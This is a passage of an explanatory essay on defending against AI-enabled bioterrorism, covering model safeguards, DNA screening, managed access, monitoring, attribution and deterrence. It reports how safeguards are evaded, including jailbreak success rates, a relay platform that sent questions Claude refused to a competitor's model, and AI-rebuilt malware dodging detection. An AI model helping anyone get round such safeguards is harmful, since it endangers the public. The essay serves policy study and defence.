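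Prevention also makes the later layers' work easier, because they face fewer attempts. If each attempt that gets past prevention has a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe, fifty such attempts carry a 64% chance of at least one catastrophe, and five carry about 10%. The benefit is larger if later layers have a fixed capacity. A police unit that can investigate 50 people a year will miss at least 450 of 500 would-be attackers. If AI refusals and rejected DNA orders made 450 of them give up, the unit could investigate everyone who remained. This would help even if those 450 were the least capable, because investigators would no longer have to search for a few dangerous people among hundreds who had little chance of succeeding. Hospitals and vaccine makers help prevention less in return, because they reduce the number of attempts only through deterrence by denial.

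### Tracking chips and guarding models

Governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons largely by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium, and Hendrycks and colleagues would control advanced AI chips in the same way. Under their licensing scheme, a seller of high-end chips would tell the government who was buying them and where they were going. Buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale and move. Inspectors would check the chips in data centres against the declared stock. Tamper-evident cameras would record between visits, and satellite images would expose undeclared sites.

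The chips could also enforce some of the rules. A chip can determine which country it is in from the time signals take to arrive from known points. Its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, could shut it down if it were in the wrong country or went too long without renewed permission to operate. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such features to reduce smuggling without ending it.

Advocates of controlling chips cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to build a model and its scores on standard tests. But that correlation concerns building a model, which takes enormous numbers of chips. Running a finished one takes far fewer, so a group that obtained a capable model could do harm with too little hardware for inspectors to notice.

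Who holds a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, therefore matters at least as much. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards without the developer's knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to give access to the weights only to employees who need it and to watch for insiders who might leak them, while governments help with background checks and warnings about hackers. They aim to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, but not the best intelligence services. Keeping those services out could take years and drive away foreign researchers, on whom American AI companies depend.

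They consider theft by a rival superpower less dangerous than publication, which would put the weights within reach of terrorists and could not be reversed. They therefore propose an international agreement not to release the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. Every country with a capable developer would need to join. As a precedent, they cite American cooperation with the Soviet Union and China on weapons of mass destruction, in which all three acted out of self-preservation. The question of whether to release such weights would come up quickly, since Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

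### How AI safeguards work

Closed models need protection too, because anyone with an account can try to misuse them. Developers can start by removing dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this seems to work better against complex abilities, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. But it is hard to find every harmful document in so much text, and some knowledge, such as how to write good code, is too useful to remove even though a model without it would be safer.

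The next step is to train the model to refuse. Human raters score its answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Developers also write their own attacks on the model and train it to resist them. The raters can be inconsistent or mistaken, and nobody can write an example of every request the model should refuse.

Separate filters outside the model check the user's request before the model receives it and the answer before the user does. A "circuit breaker" inside the model interrupts it when its internal activity resembles the processing of weapons-related topics. After release, the company can also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns.

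The evidence on how well these safeguards work is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite AI systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got past their defences. Bengio and colleagues found that sophisticated attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. If the tries were independent, about 7% of them would succeed, compared with about 0.01% for a system that fails once in 10,000 tries. Hendrycks and colleagues were describing the best-protected systems, which probably explains part of the difference. According to SFist, experts who test chatbots for AI companies told the New York Times in 2026 that several chatbots had given them detailed information on turning pathogens into weapons. One expert compared the protections to a "flimsy wooden fence". The companies replied that the information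 was already public and did not enable real-world harm. Strong safeguards therefore seem possible, but developers do not apply them everywhere.

When each try has a 7% chance of success, the number of tries an attacker gets matters greatly. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to verify the identity of customers who seek sensitive help and to cut off those who try to defeat the safeguards, so that an attacker would have to pass the identity check again before making more attempts. They also want governments to test the safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. They would presume developers partly responsible when their systems help someone cause serious harm, and they prefer this to licensing because they think best practice changes too quickly for regulators to write it down.

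A filter also needs a rule for what to block. Banning whole topics is simple, but it blocks defenders along with attackers. Relying on users' stated purpose is no better, because attackers can leave out their bad intentions. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* describes two requests for identical actions on a company's computer systems, one of which opened by stating a malicious purpose. Three leading models refused that request and complied with the other.

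The framework instead assesses the technical content of each request on five points:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out;
- how much harm that attack could do;
- how much expertise the answer would supply;
- how much it would help a defender;
- how often legitimate users ask for such things.

For example, a user might ask an AI system to check a program for unused code, find its security flaws, write an attack that exploits them, or find vulnerable targets on the internet and launch the attack. All four requests concern the security of the same program, so a topic ban would treat them much alike. Only the last two would have the AI do a substantial part of an attacker's work, and many security professionals have good reason to make the first two. Each organisation still has to decide which requests to refuse. The framework applies to one request at a time, so its developers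 recommend monitoring that considers a user's requests together.

### Managed access

Some requests are dangerous from one person and valuable from another, which makes them hard to judge by content alone. Under managed access, a company also considers who the user is. It may check their identity, employer and reason for wanting a capability, and then monitor how they use it.

The checks can become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous. A developer might offer everyone a tool that explains common security mistakes, and encourage hospitals and schools to adopt it. It might let only vetted security researchers use a tool that writes working attacks, and monitor their use. It could keep the most dangerous tools to itself and run tests for other organisations, so that they learn their weaknesses without getting the tools.

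A developer choosing whom to admit first has to consider whether the user can keep the tool safe and how many other people the user's work protects. The maintainers of widely used free software, for example, protect many people. Defenders who get a capability before the public does, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing in 2026, can repair flaws before attackers have the same help in finding them. Biology has a similar scheme. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported in November 2026 that Britain had set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to speed up research into medicines and vaccines as well as work on preventing misuse, and Google DeepMind plans to give the lab trusted access to its leading models.

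The organisations that most need help often struggle to get it when access requires vetting. A small hospital with one computer technician may fail a vetting process that a large bank would pass easily. It would then benefit only indirectly, through safer software from its suppliers.

### Screening DNA orders

Gene synthesis offers a different kind of control point for prevention, because the customer needs a physical product. *CRC-Screen* (2026) describes the usual procedure among members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's main screening body. If an ordered sequence closely matches one on the lists of known pathogens and toxins, the company sends the order to a human reviewer and may ask the customer to attest to a legitimate use.

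*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends stronger screening of DNA customers and the sequences they order. Companies would verify customers, check the protein that a piece of DNA encodes as well as the DNA itself, agree on which sequences are dangerous, and keep secure records of what they have made. A laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser can make DNA without placing an order, so the review also recommends that manufacturers build screening into the machines, restrict them to authorised users and update the software regularly.

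Tests have found weaknesses in screening. The same review reports that screening practices differ substantially between companies, and it cites a study in which researchers obtained DNA corresponding to controlled agents from commercial suppliers. The study of AI-altered proteins that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense cites tested the screening software. In that study, which began in about October 2023, researchers led by Microsoft redesigned toxins on a computer. According to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, the software missed up to 100% of the redesigned versions of one toxin, ricin.

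Microsoft says the researchers worked discreetly for ten months on a repair, which went to DNA companies around the world, before publishing their results in *Science* in October 2025. After the repair, the screening tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reported. This figure covers the sequences of most concern across the study, so it can't properly be compared with the rate from before the repair, which was the worst result for a single toxin. No one knows how many of the redesigned proteins would work, because the researchers never made them.

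The study offers some support for prevention. Well-intentioned researchers found the weakness, and one repair improved many companies' defences at once. But it showed that comparing orders with known sequences works less well when AI can produce unfamiliar ones. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a proposal from May 2026, would have software predict what a sequence does, whether or not it resembles anything on a list. It would start with toxins, the easiest case, and move on to more complicated functions of pathogens.

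Legal requirements have lagged behind the technology. According to *ADAPT*, screening began as a voluntary industry standard in 2009, and the first government policy, an American framework, followed in 2010. The US government's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for stricter screening requirements and a way for companies to share data. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a later report by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the official American list contained only 63 agents and toxins, and that export rules for foreign orders brought the total to about 150. American law put special safeguards on orders for these, but screening beyond the lists was uneven across the industry.

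Governments have hesitated to require DNA synthesis screening partly because a country that does so alone puts its own companies at a disadvantage. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* argues that free, automatic screening that keeps customers' orders private would remove much of that disadvantage. It suggests that the Biological Weapons Convention may already oblige its members to require such screening, because Article IV requires them to take any necessary measures to prevent the development or acquisition of biological weapons on their territory. It predicts that screening will prevent widespread access to pandemic agents for many years, although advances in protein design will gradually make screening less effective.

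### Difficulty that nobody designed

Much of the protection against biological attack has always come from the difficulty of making a weapon. CSIS estimates that the American biological weapons programme of the Second World War employed about 4,500 people. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons with fewer than two dozen technical members and a budget in the millions of dollars, and failed. In 2017 two Canadian scientists rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus for about $100,000, for vaccine and cancer research. They were experts, but the trend towards lower costs and fewer staff is clear.

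AI might lower the remaining barrier by helping people without training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety filters. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants used a harmless virus in laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received equipment and materials but no instruction beyond safety training.

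Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.6). So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core tasks. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help, but better evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists.

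*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result for work done entirely at a computer. Its 57 novices answered difficult biology questions and solved design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice using them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

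The comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes two laboratory studies from 2025, with eight and ten participants, that also showed no clear benefit from AI, although the second study's results leaned in its favour. It is evidently easier for AI to help people answer questions than to help them do experiments.

The reason the novices failed in the laboratory matters for prevention, because a lack of manual skill should remain a barrier for longer than bad advice from a chatbot. Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, said that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) measured this effect by re-examining the participants'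 notebooks and conversations with the AI models, focusing on a task that required choosing the right materials before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom 12 (21%) finished the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials with the right method in their last attempt, which would make the success rate 41%.

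That second figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, since people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes, and expect a new trial to find a larger benefit. Until someone runs one, the evidence that newer models help novices in the laboratory remains indirect.

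*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people have also overestimated the manual barrier. Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to put into words. The paper estimates that a beginner can learn basic laboratory techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The trial partly supports this view. More than half the internet-only group learned to grow cells, and five completed all three core tasks without AI. The other 71 did not, even with a working laboratory and the right materials somewhere in the stockroom, which a real attacker would have to arrange without attracting attention.

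People who favour prevention see the uncertainty as a reason to act early, because a barrier that depends on people's lack of knowledge can't be restored once they have learned it. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI risks, one of the trial's authors urged companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because safeguards take months to develop. Four leading models came out during the trial, so a company that waited for the results would have been releasing newer systems in the meantime.

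### The burden on legitimate users

Most people who ask an AI system about viruses or order DNA mean no harm, and restrictions slow their work and sometimes keep them from getting results. Some scientists told the New York Times that tighter limits on AI in biology could slow medical progress, including the search for new drugs, SFist reported. Brian Hie of Stanford University used an AI system called Evo to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria. Newer versions can design proteins that might fight cancer, but they could also produce new toxins. If a developer removed the ability to produce toxins, the system might well become less useful for cancer research.

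Supporters of prevention reply that access can be graded. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep strict safeguards on new anonymous accounts and relax them for business customers and virologists with verified identities. CSIS recommends sorting DNA orders by the risk of what the sequence does, so that companies would have less work screening routine orders. According to METR's post, early practice with safeguards also lets developers reduce the number of harmless scientific questions that their models refuse.

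Giving verified scientists a looser filter could greatly reduce the number of harmless questions an AI company blocks. Suppose a company receives a million harmless biology questions a day and its filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, or 10,000. If verified scientists ask 70% of the questions and their filter blocks only 0.1%, the total falls to 3,700. But the company accepts more risk from those accounts, so it depends on its identity checks to keep out thieves and impostors.

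Grading also helps most those who can easily prove their credentials. A university virologist can point to an employer and a publication record, but an independent researcher or a small laboratory in a poor country may have nobody to vouch for them. Anderson's objection about Sudanese pathologists still applies to them, unless someone funds a way to check people who aren't affiliated with well-known institutions.

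## The case for detection and deterrence first

A scientist with a real laboratory job can pass most of the checks that prevention relies on. A government can avoid them altogether, because it can train its own staff, equip its own laboratory and run an open-weight model with the safeguards removed. People who put detection and deterrence first usually have attackers like these in mind. Even if suppliers can't turn these attackers away, others may notice their preparations, and fear of the consequences may deter them.

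Advocates argue for detection and deterrence together because a penalty deters only people who expect to be identified. A life sentence won't deter a poisoner who is sure that doctors will blame a natural illness. Detection also depends on deterrence, though less completely. If an AI company spots a dangerous user and only closes the account, that user can easily open another one elsewhere.

Governments have often had good reason to expect that a biological weapons programme would stay secret. In their introduction to a Nuclear Threat Initiative essay collection (NTI, 2024), Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif cite a review of the 44 countries suspected of pursuing such weapons since 1915. Of these, 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. The suspicion was therefore mistaken or premature for almost half. A real programme that nobody can confirm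 goes unpunished, and a false suspicion can lead a government to start its own, since governments have often justified their programmes by pointing to an enemy's.

### RAND's biosecurity strategy

In August 2026 RAND (2026), an American research organisation, published a strategy for reducing the risk of biological attacks that use AI. Steph Guerra, the molecular biologist who led the team, said on a RAND podcast (2026) that the report focuses on events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed about 7 million people by confirmed counts. The closest precedent she gave from the past century or so was the 1918 influenza, which killed an estimated 50 to 100 million.

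According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, the team assessed what different kinds of attacker could do at each step from the first idea to a finished weapon, then looked for measures that would hinder them at the main steps. This produced nine measures in four groups.

| Group | Measures | What they include | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
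| Access to information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open-weight models; managed access to sensitive AI systems | Prevention |
| Access to materials | 1 | Wider screening of products and customers | Prevention |
| Detecting misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of AI use; sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments | Detection |
| Deterring attacks | 3 | Early warning; attribution; rapid outbreak response | Detection and rapid response, for the sake of deterrence |

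Four of RAND's nine measures are preventive, but RAND argues that prevention works only on some attackers. A lone individual with little money or training may fail because a supplier refuses an order or a model refuses a question. A well-funded group or a state can work around those refusals, but is more likely to give up if an attack becomes costlier or discovery becomes more likely. In RAND's interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra likewise says that model safeguards might stop a lone actor, but that slowing a state with a weapons programme might take early detection and attribution.

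Her team's own tests partly explain this view. They found that several open-weight models were comparable in capability to the leading closed ones, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. Such models weaken both prevention and the monitoring of AI use. RAND therefore wants detection in the physical world as well as online, because an attacker with a private AI model still needs DNA, equipment and somewhere to work.

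RAND's most distinctive claim is that signals should be pooled across companies. An attacker might question several AI models, ask several DNA companies for quotes and buy equipment from separate vendors. Each company would see something ambiguous, and only someone who saw all of it would recognise the pattern. RAND concludes that pooling these signals requires shared infrastructure, which no company, agency or country can build alone.

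A calculation shows why pooling could help so much. Suppose a million people each deal with an AI company, a DNA supplier and an equipment seller, and each firm flags 1% of its innocent customers and 60% of the attackers as suspicious. An investigator who relied on the AI company alone would look into 10,000 innocent people and find 60% of the attackers. One who had all three lists and followed up only the names on at least two would look into about 300 innocent people and find 65% of the attackers. Pooling improves both numbers at once, which no adjustment to a single firm's threshold could do.

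The calculation assumes that innocent people trigger the three alarms independently, but some don't. Suppose a thousand of the million are vaccine researchers, who ask about viruses, order viral DNA and buy incubators, so that each alarm goes off for half of them. If the overall rate at each firm stays at 1%, the pooled list grows to about 770 innocent people, and nearly two thirds of them are the researchers. Pooling still flags far fewer innocent people than a single firm's list. But its mistakes fall mostly on the scientists whose work a country would need in a pandemic, so investigators have to be able to recognise legitimate research quickly.

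Anthropic's experience gives the claim some support. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used the company's model Claude to find suppliers for goods with both civilian and military uses. Each quote request, tender document and supplier search looked mundane, but together with briefings that openly described how to evade European trade controls, they looked like a smuggling operation. Anthropic could see the pattern because so much of the work went through one account. RAND proposes the harder task of detecting such patterns across competing firms and several countries.

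RAND acknowledges that some of the safeguards will take years to build and test, and that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone. Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. RAND uses that as a reason to start now.

### From a signal to a penalty

Deterrence by punishment depends on a chain of steps. Somebody notices a signal, a person decides whether it matters, the information reaches an organisation with the power to act, investigators establish who is responsible, and a court or government imposes a penalty.

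Anthropic's report describes a case from May 2026 that followed most of this chain. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, in ways that affected how it spreads and escapes the immune system. Such work can help vaccine design but can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. That combination led Anthropic to investigate further after the block.

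The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform sent its traffic through American computers and hid its content by using an arrangement under which the provider keeps no record of conversations. When Claude was likely to refuse a question, the software passed it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities.

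The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. Monitoring, review and sharing had all worked, but the operator lost only some accounts, which were easy to replace. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists meant any harm, and it withheld their names and countries because identifying them could endanger them. A further penalty seems implausible, since work supported by a researcher's own government is unlikely to be a crime there.

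The episode also shows why the sharing step matters. Anthropic saw the questions Claude refused, while a competitor received the same questions without seeing the refusals. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends linking industries in a related way, by screening metadata and audit logs (automatic records of what a system did) before DNA synthesis.

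In a biological attack, the first signal may be an unusual cluster of patients or a trace of a virus in sewage. Doctors and laboratory staff then have to decide whether it is an error, an ordinary disease or something new. They tell national health agencies, which tell other countries. To identify the attacker, scientists can compare the pathogen's genes with those of samples from elsewhere, while police and intelligence officers trace purchases, travel and messages.

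Genetic comparison can show very precisely where a pathogen came from. *A New Role for Public Health in Bioterrorism Deterrence* (Kosal, 2014) describes how polio returned to Indonesia after nine polio-free years. Genetic fingerprinting traced the strain to northern Nigeria by way of Sudan, and its closest match was a sample collected in Saudi Arabia in December 2004. Still, investigators could only suspect that a returning pilgrim or foreign worker had carried it to Java. Genes can link a virus to a place or a laboratory's stock, but someone else may have stolen the stock or copied the sequence.

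Detection can start earlier if governments watch for weapons programmes as well as outbreaks. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to exchange reports on their defensive research, past programmes and disease outbreaks. An essay in the NTI collection by four UN disarmament researchers reports that 47 members had never submitted one by December 2023, and that nobody regularly checks the contents. The essay suggests supplementing the reports with public information such as scientific papers, company purchases, satellite images and photographs that staff post online. None of these is likely to prove that a country has a weapons programme, but several together might justify asking it questions.

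A long chain from detection to punishment is fragile because every step has to succeed. Suppose monitoring flags 90% of attackers, reviewers recognise 90% of those, the warning reaches the right agency half the time, investigators prove who was responsible in 60% of those cases, and half of those end in a serious penalty. An attacker's chance of serious punishment is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 12%. Perfect monitoring would raise it only to 13.5%, while perfect sharing of warnings would double it to 24%. Better classifiers therefore add little deterrence in a country where companies have no agency to report to.

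The early steps are useful even without the later ones, because an agency can stop an attack without convicting anyone. In this example, the right people learn of 40% of the attackers, more than three times as many as they punish.

### Ten attackers among ten million users

Attackers are so rare that even an accurate monitor flags mostly innocent people. Suppose an AI service has 10 million users, 10 of whom are planning an attack, and its monitor flags 90% of attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag nine attackers and about 10,000 innocent users. Fewer than one in a thousand of those flagged would be an attacker, so reporting them all to the police would be unreasonable.

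A second check can clear most of the innocent users who were flagged if it uses different evidence. Suppose that trained reviewers examine each flagged account's history and what is known of the user's employer, and that they keep 90% of the remaining attackers under suspicion and clear 99% of the innocent users. Suppose also that a third check, perhaps a direct inquiry or a comparison with DNA orders, is equally accurate. The table shows who remains under suspicion at each stage.

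| Stage | Attackers | Innocent users | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
| After the automatic monitor | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| After the second check | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| After the third check | 7.3 | 1 | 88% |

The company can match its response to the share of flagged users who are attackers. After the first stage, it might restrict what the model will answer, which would inconvenience an innocent user only slightly. After the second, it might ask for proof of identity. It would wait until after the third to report anyone to the police, who would then investigate about eight people, seven of them attackers.

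Each check also misses a tenth of the attackers who reach it, so the three together miss more than a quarter. The company also has to pay the reviewers. If each of the 10,000 accounts takes 15 minutes, the second check needs about 2,500 hours of work, or roughly 16 people for a month. If a company expanded its monitoring without hiring reviewers, it would flag more accounts but nobody would review them.

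The second check's accuracy depends on new evidence. If the reviewers only reread the messages that triggered the alarm, they may flag a virologist's innocent questions just as the software did. This would be another correlated failure, with both checks raising the same false alarms. If the reviewers cleared only half of the innocent users, 5,000 would remain alongside the eight attackers, and the third check would still leave 50 innocent people under suspicion.

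Narrowing the search helps, since attackers are a larger share of some groups than of others. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Even in that group, most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for harm. Its investigators could not determine the purpose of the work by reading more carefully, because the same experiment may serve a vaccine or a weapon, and the scientist may not know which. Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive.

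Anthropic described what its detection team had found and concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. This kind of managed access is a preventive measure.

### Denial and punishment, certainty and severity

Deterrence by denial doesn't require the defender to know who the attacker is, while deterrence by punishment requires a name, evidence and the power to act on them. But a country with poor defences may still deter an attack by threatening punishment if it can reliably find the attacker afterwards.

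Of RAND's three deterrence measures, early warning and rapid outbreak response mainly support denial, and attribution mainly supports punishment, though the boundary is not always clear. Attribution is classed here as punishment because secrecy matters to an attacking state chiefly as a way to avoid the sanctions, retaliation or disgrace that exposure brings. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher who wrote the NTI collection's essay on attribution, calls it a form of denial, because it denies a state the secrecy that made the attack worthwhile.

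Denial can backfire when defences are visibly weak. In the same collection, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that defence against biological weapons is generally poor, and that advertising this defence could encourage states and terrorist groups to seek the weapons. She would put more emphasis on how bad a bargain the weapons are for anyone who tries to acquire them. Her argument is a reason not to rely on denial until the necessary hospitals, tests and vaccines exist.

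The main choice in punishment is whether to make it more certain or more severe. The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that a moderate punishment which is sure to follow impresses people more than a terrible one they hope to escape, and later research on policing largely supports that view. The decision rule alone does not support it, because a 10% chance of 20 years in prison and a 5% chance of 40 years both amount to two expected years.

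Certainty matters more here because the penalties for mass murder are already about as severe as a legal system allows. The chance of being caught, however, can be very low, and raising it from 2% to 10% multiplies the expected penalty by five. Catching more attackers also leaves fewer at large, which longer sentences for the few who are caught would not do.

The certainty of punishment also depends on whether anyone will act on the evidence. Lewis points out that attribution deters only if the attacker expects the punishment to outweigh the gains from the attack. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the United States hinted at a nuclear response to chemical or biological attack. Because it can retaliate alone, it would need only to convince itself of who was responsible. A small country would have to persuade allies, courts or the United Nations, which takes better evidence and more willingness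 to reveal it.

Revealing how investigators gathered the evidence can teach an adversary which methods to evade. Lewis suggests an approach similar to the one states take with nuclear weapons, demonstrating the capability convincingly while keeping the details vague. An attacker who doesn't know what investigators can trace has to worry about every method they might use. CGSR's workshop summary reports renewed interest in the Pentagon in tailoring deterrence to the particular features of biological threats, two years after participants had seen little concern about whether the existing strategy worked.

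### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Governments may also want to deter each other from building certain AI systems at all. Hendrycks and colleagues, who would rely on prevention against terrorists, proposed such a scheme for the great powers in the same 2025 paper. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

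Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, would give its rivals a reason to sabotage the project before it finished. If the state succeeded, it might dominate them. If it lost control of the system, they might suffer along with everyone else. The rivals could start with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training, and finally attack data centres or their power supplies. A state that expected this would gain little from racing. Hendrycks and colleagues believe something like this situation already exists. They want governments to stabilise it by making clear which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections that separate threatening projects from ordinary ones.

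MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, since the threat is that the project will fail. It depends heavily on detection, because a state can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on this weakness. Rivals can track chips and data centres, which are easy to count, and still miss an improvement in methods that lets a modest project advance quickly. They can also mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one and attack it. Under MAIM, a false alarm could therefore lead to the bombing of a nuclear-armed country's data centre, whereas one at an AI company wastes an hour of a reviewer's time.

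*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND (2025), questioned the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a nuclear attack would be impossible to overlook, and no defence could prevent the retaliation. An AI research programme may cross the line gradually, and the sabotage that MAIM relies on may fail or only cause a delay. A state that expected sabotage might also respond by hiding its work, hardening its sites or speeding up its programme, all of which are bad for stability.

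A defender of MAIM can reply that deterrence does not need certainty. The largest AI projects use enormous amounts of electricity, employ many people and depend on companies whose secrets spies have a fair chance of stealing. A government with a 50% chance of losing a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars might well prefer to negotiate. This argument is strongest while leading models require huge, conspicuous sites, and it weakens as better methods reduce the computing power needed. Deterrence also does little to restrain a state that believes it is about to lose the race anyway. The inspections and clear rules that the proposal calls for would be useful even to people who reject the threat behind them.

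### Attackers who hide, and attackers who don't care

Attribution is hard, and AI may be making it harder. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated computer attack as a sign of a well-funded state. Anthropic says this no longer works, because AI has given individuals abilities that once required teams. One espionage group, which Anthropic links to Russia, had AI agents test its malware against security software and automatically rebuild it until the software no longer recognised it. Detection that relies on recognising known tools quickly becomes less useful against such a group.

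Lewis replies that attribution can help even if the attacker has the advantage. A state that has to disguise its weapon spends more on it and may have to accept one that is less destructive or slower to prepare. He calls this "deterrence by difficulty". It gives defenders a reason to invest in forensic science even when each pound they spend costs the attacker less than a pound, although a defender with a small budget may reasonably find better uses for the money.

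Some attackers don't mind being identified. Terrorist groups usually want credit, and an individual terrorist may expect to die. A state may use an outlawed weapon openly to frighten its opponents, or hold one as a "poor man's atomic bomb" that works only if others know about it. Attribution has almost no effect in these cases. Lewis guesses that about half the motive for pursuing biological weapons is the ability to attack covertly, and that effective attribution could remove at most half of that. He estimates that it would reduce future biological weapons activity by 10% to 25%. He expects better intelligence on secret programmes to do more, since it could also deter states that want to develop a weapon in secret and then display it.

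His figures are one expert's guess, but their rough scale is sensible. Even at the top of his range, three quarters of the activity would remain. Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane, also writing for NTI, would limit the capabilities of terrorists, whose aims may be apocalyptic, and reserve transparency, attribution and accountability for states.

Kosal thinks deterrence can still reach terrorists indirectly. A bomber may be willing to die, but the people who finance or shelter the bomber usually aren't, so a government can threaten them. They may also fear the disease itself. Polio's return hit countries with weak public health systems hardest, and a contagious weapon would probably do the same, harming the communities a group claims to defend. This could work on an organisation with a home population and sponsors, but it does little to deter a lone man with a grievance who buys his own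 equipment.

Against an attacker who is indifferent to prison, the case for putting detection and deterrence first rests on detection alone. His orders for materials can still attract attention, and police can arrest him before he acts. Advocates therefore have a stronger argument when they describe deterrence as a benefit of good detection than when they treat it as the main defence.

### Privacy

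Monitoring covers everyone who uses a service, and nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. People tell AI systems about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. If they believe a company may pass what they say to the police, some will stop asking for help, including patients who want to understand a frightening diagnosis. Pooling data adds to the privacy risk, because a database that combines someone's conversations, purchases and laboratory orders reveals far more than any of those records separately. A government could also build such a database to catch poisoners and later use it to identify journalists.

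Privacy protections can also shelter attackers. Hospitals and law firms have duties of confidentiality, so they are drawn to providers that keep no record of conversations, but the chikungunya platform used the same arrangement to hide its customers' work. Abolishing it would close one gap but expose many legitimate secrets, and determined users could move to an open-weight model anyway.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument for surveillance to its extreme. He imagines a technology that would let almost anyone destroy a city with simple materials. If even one person in a million wanted to do so, civilisation could survive only by stopping nearly every attempt. Bostrom calls the capacity to do this "preventive policing", and illustrates it with a device, fitted with cameras and microphones, that everyone would wear around the neck. Software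 would interpret the recordings and flag anything suspicious to a human officer, who could send help or police. He estimates that the system might cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

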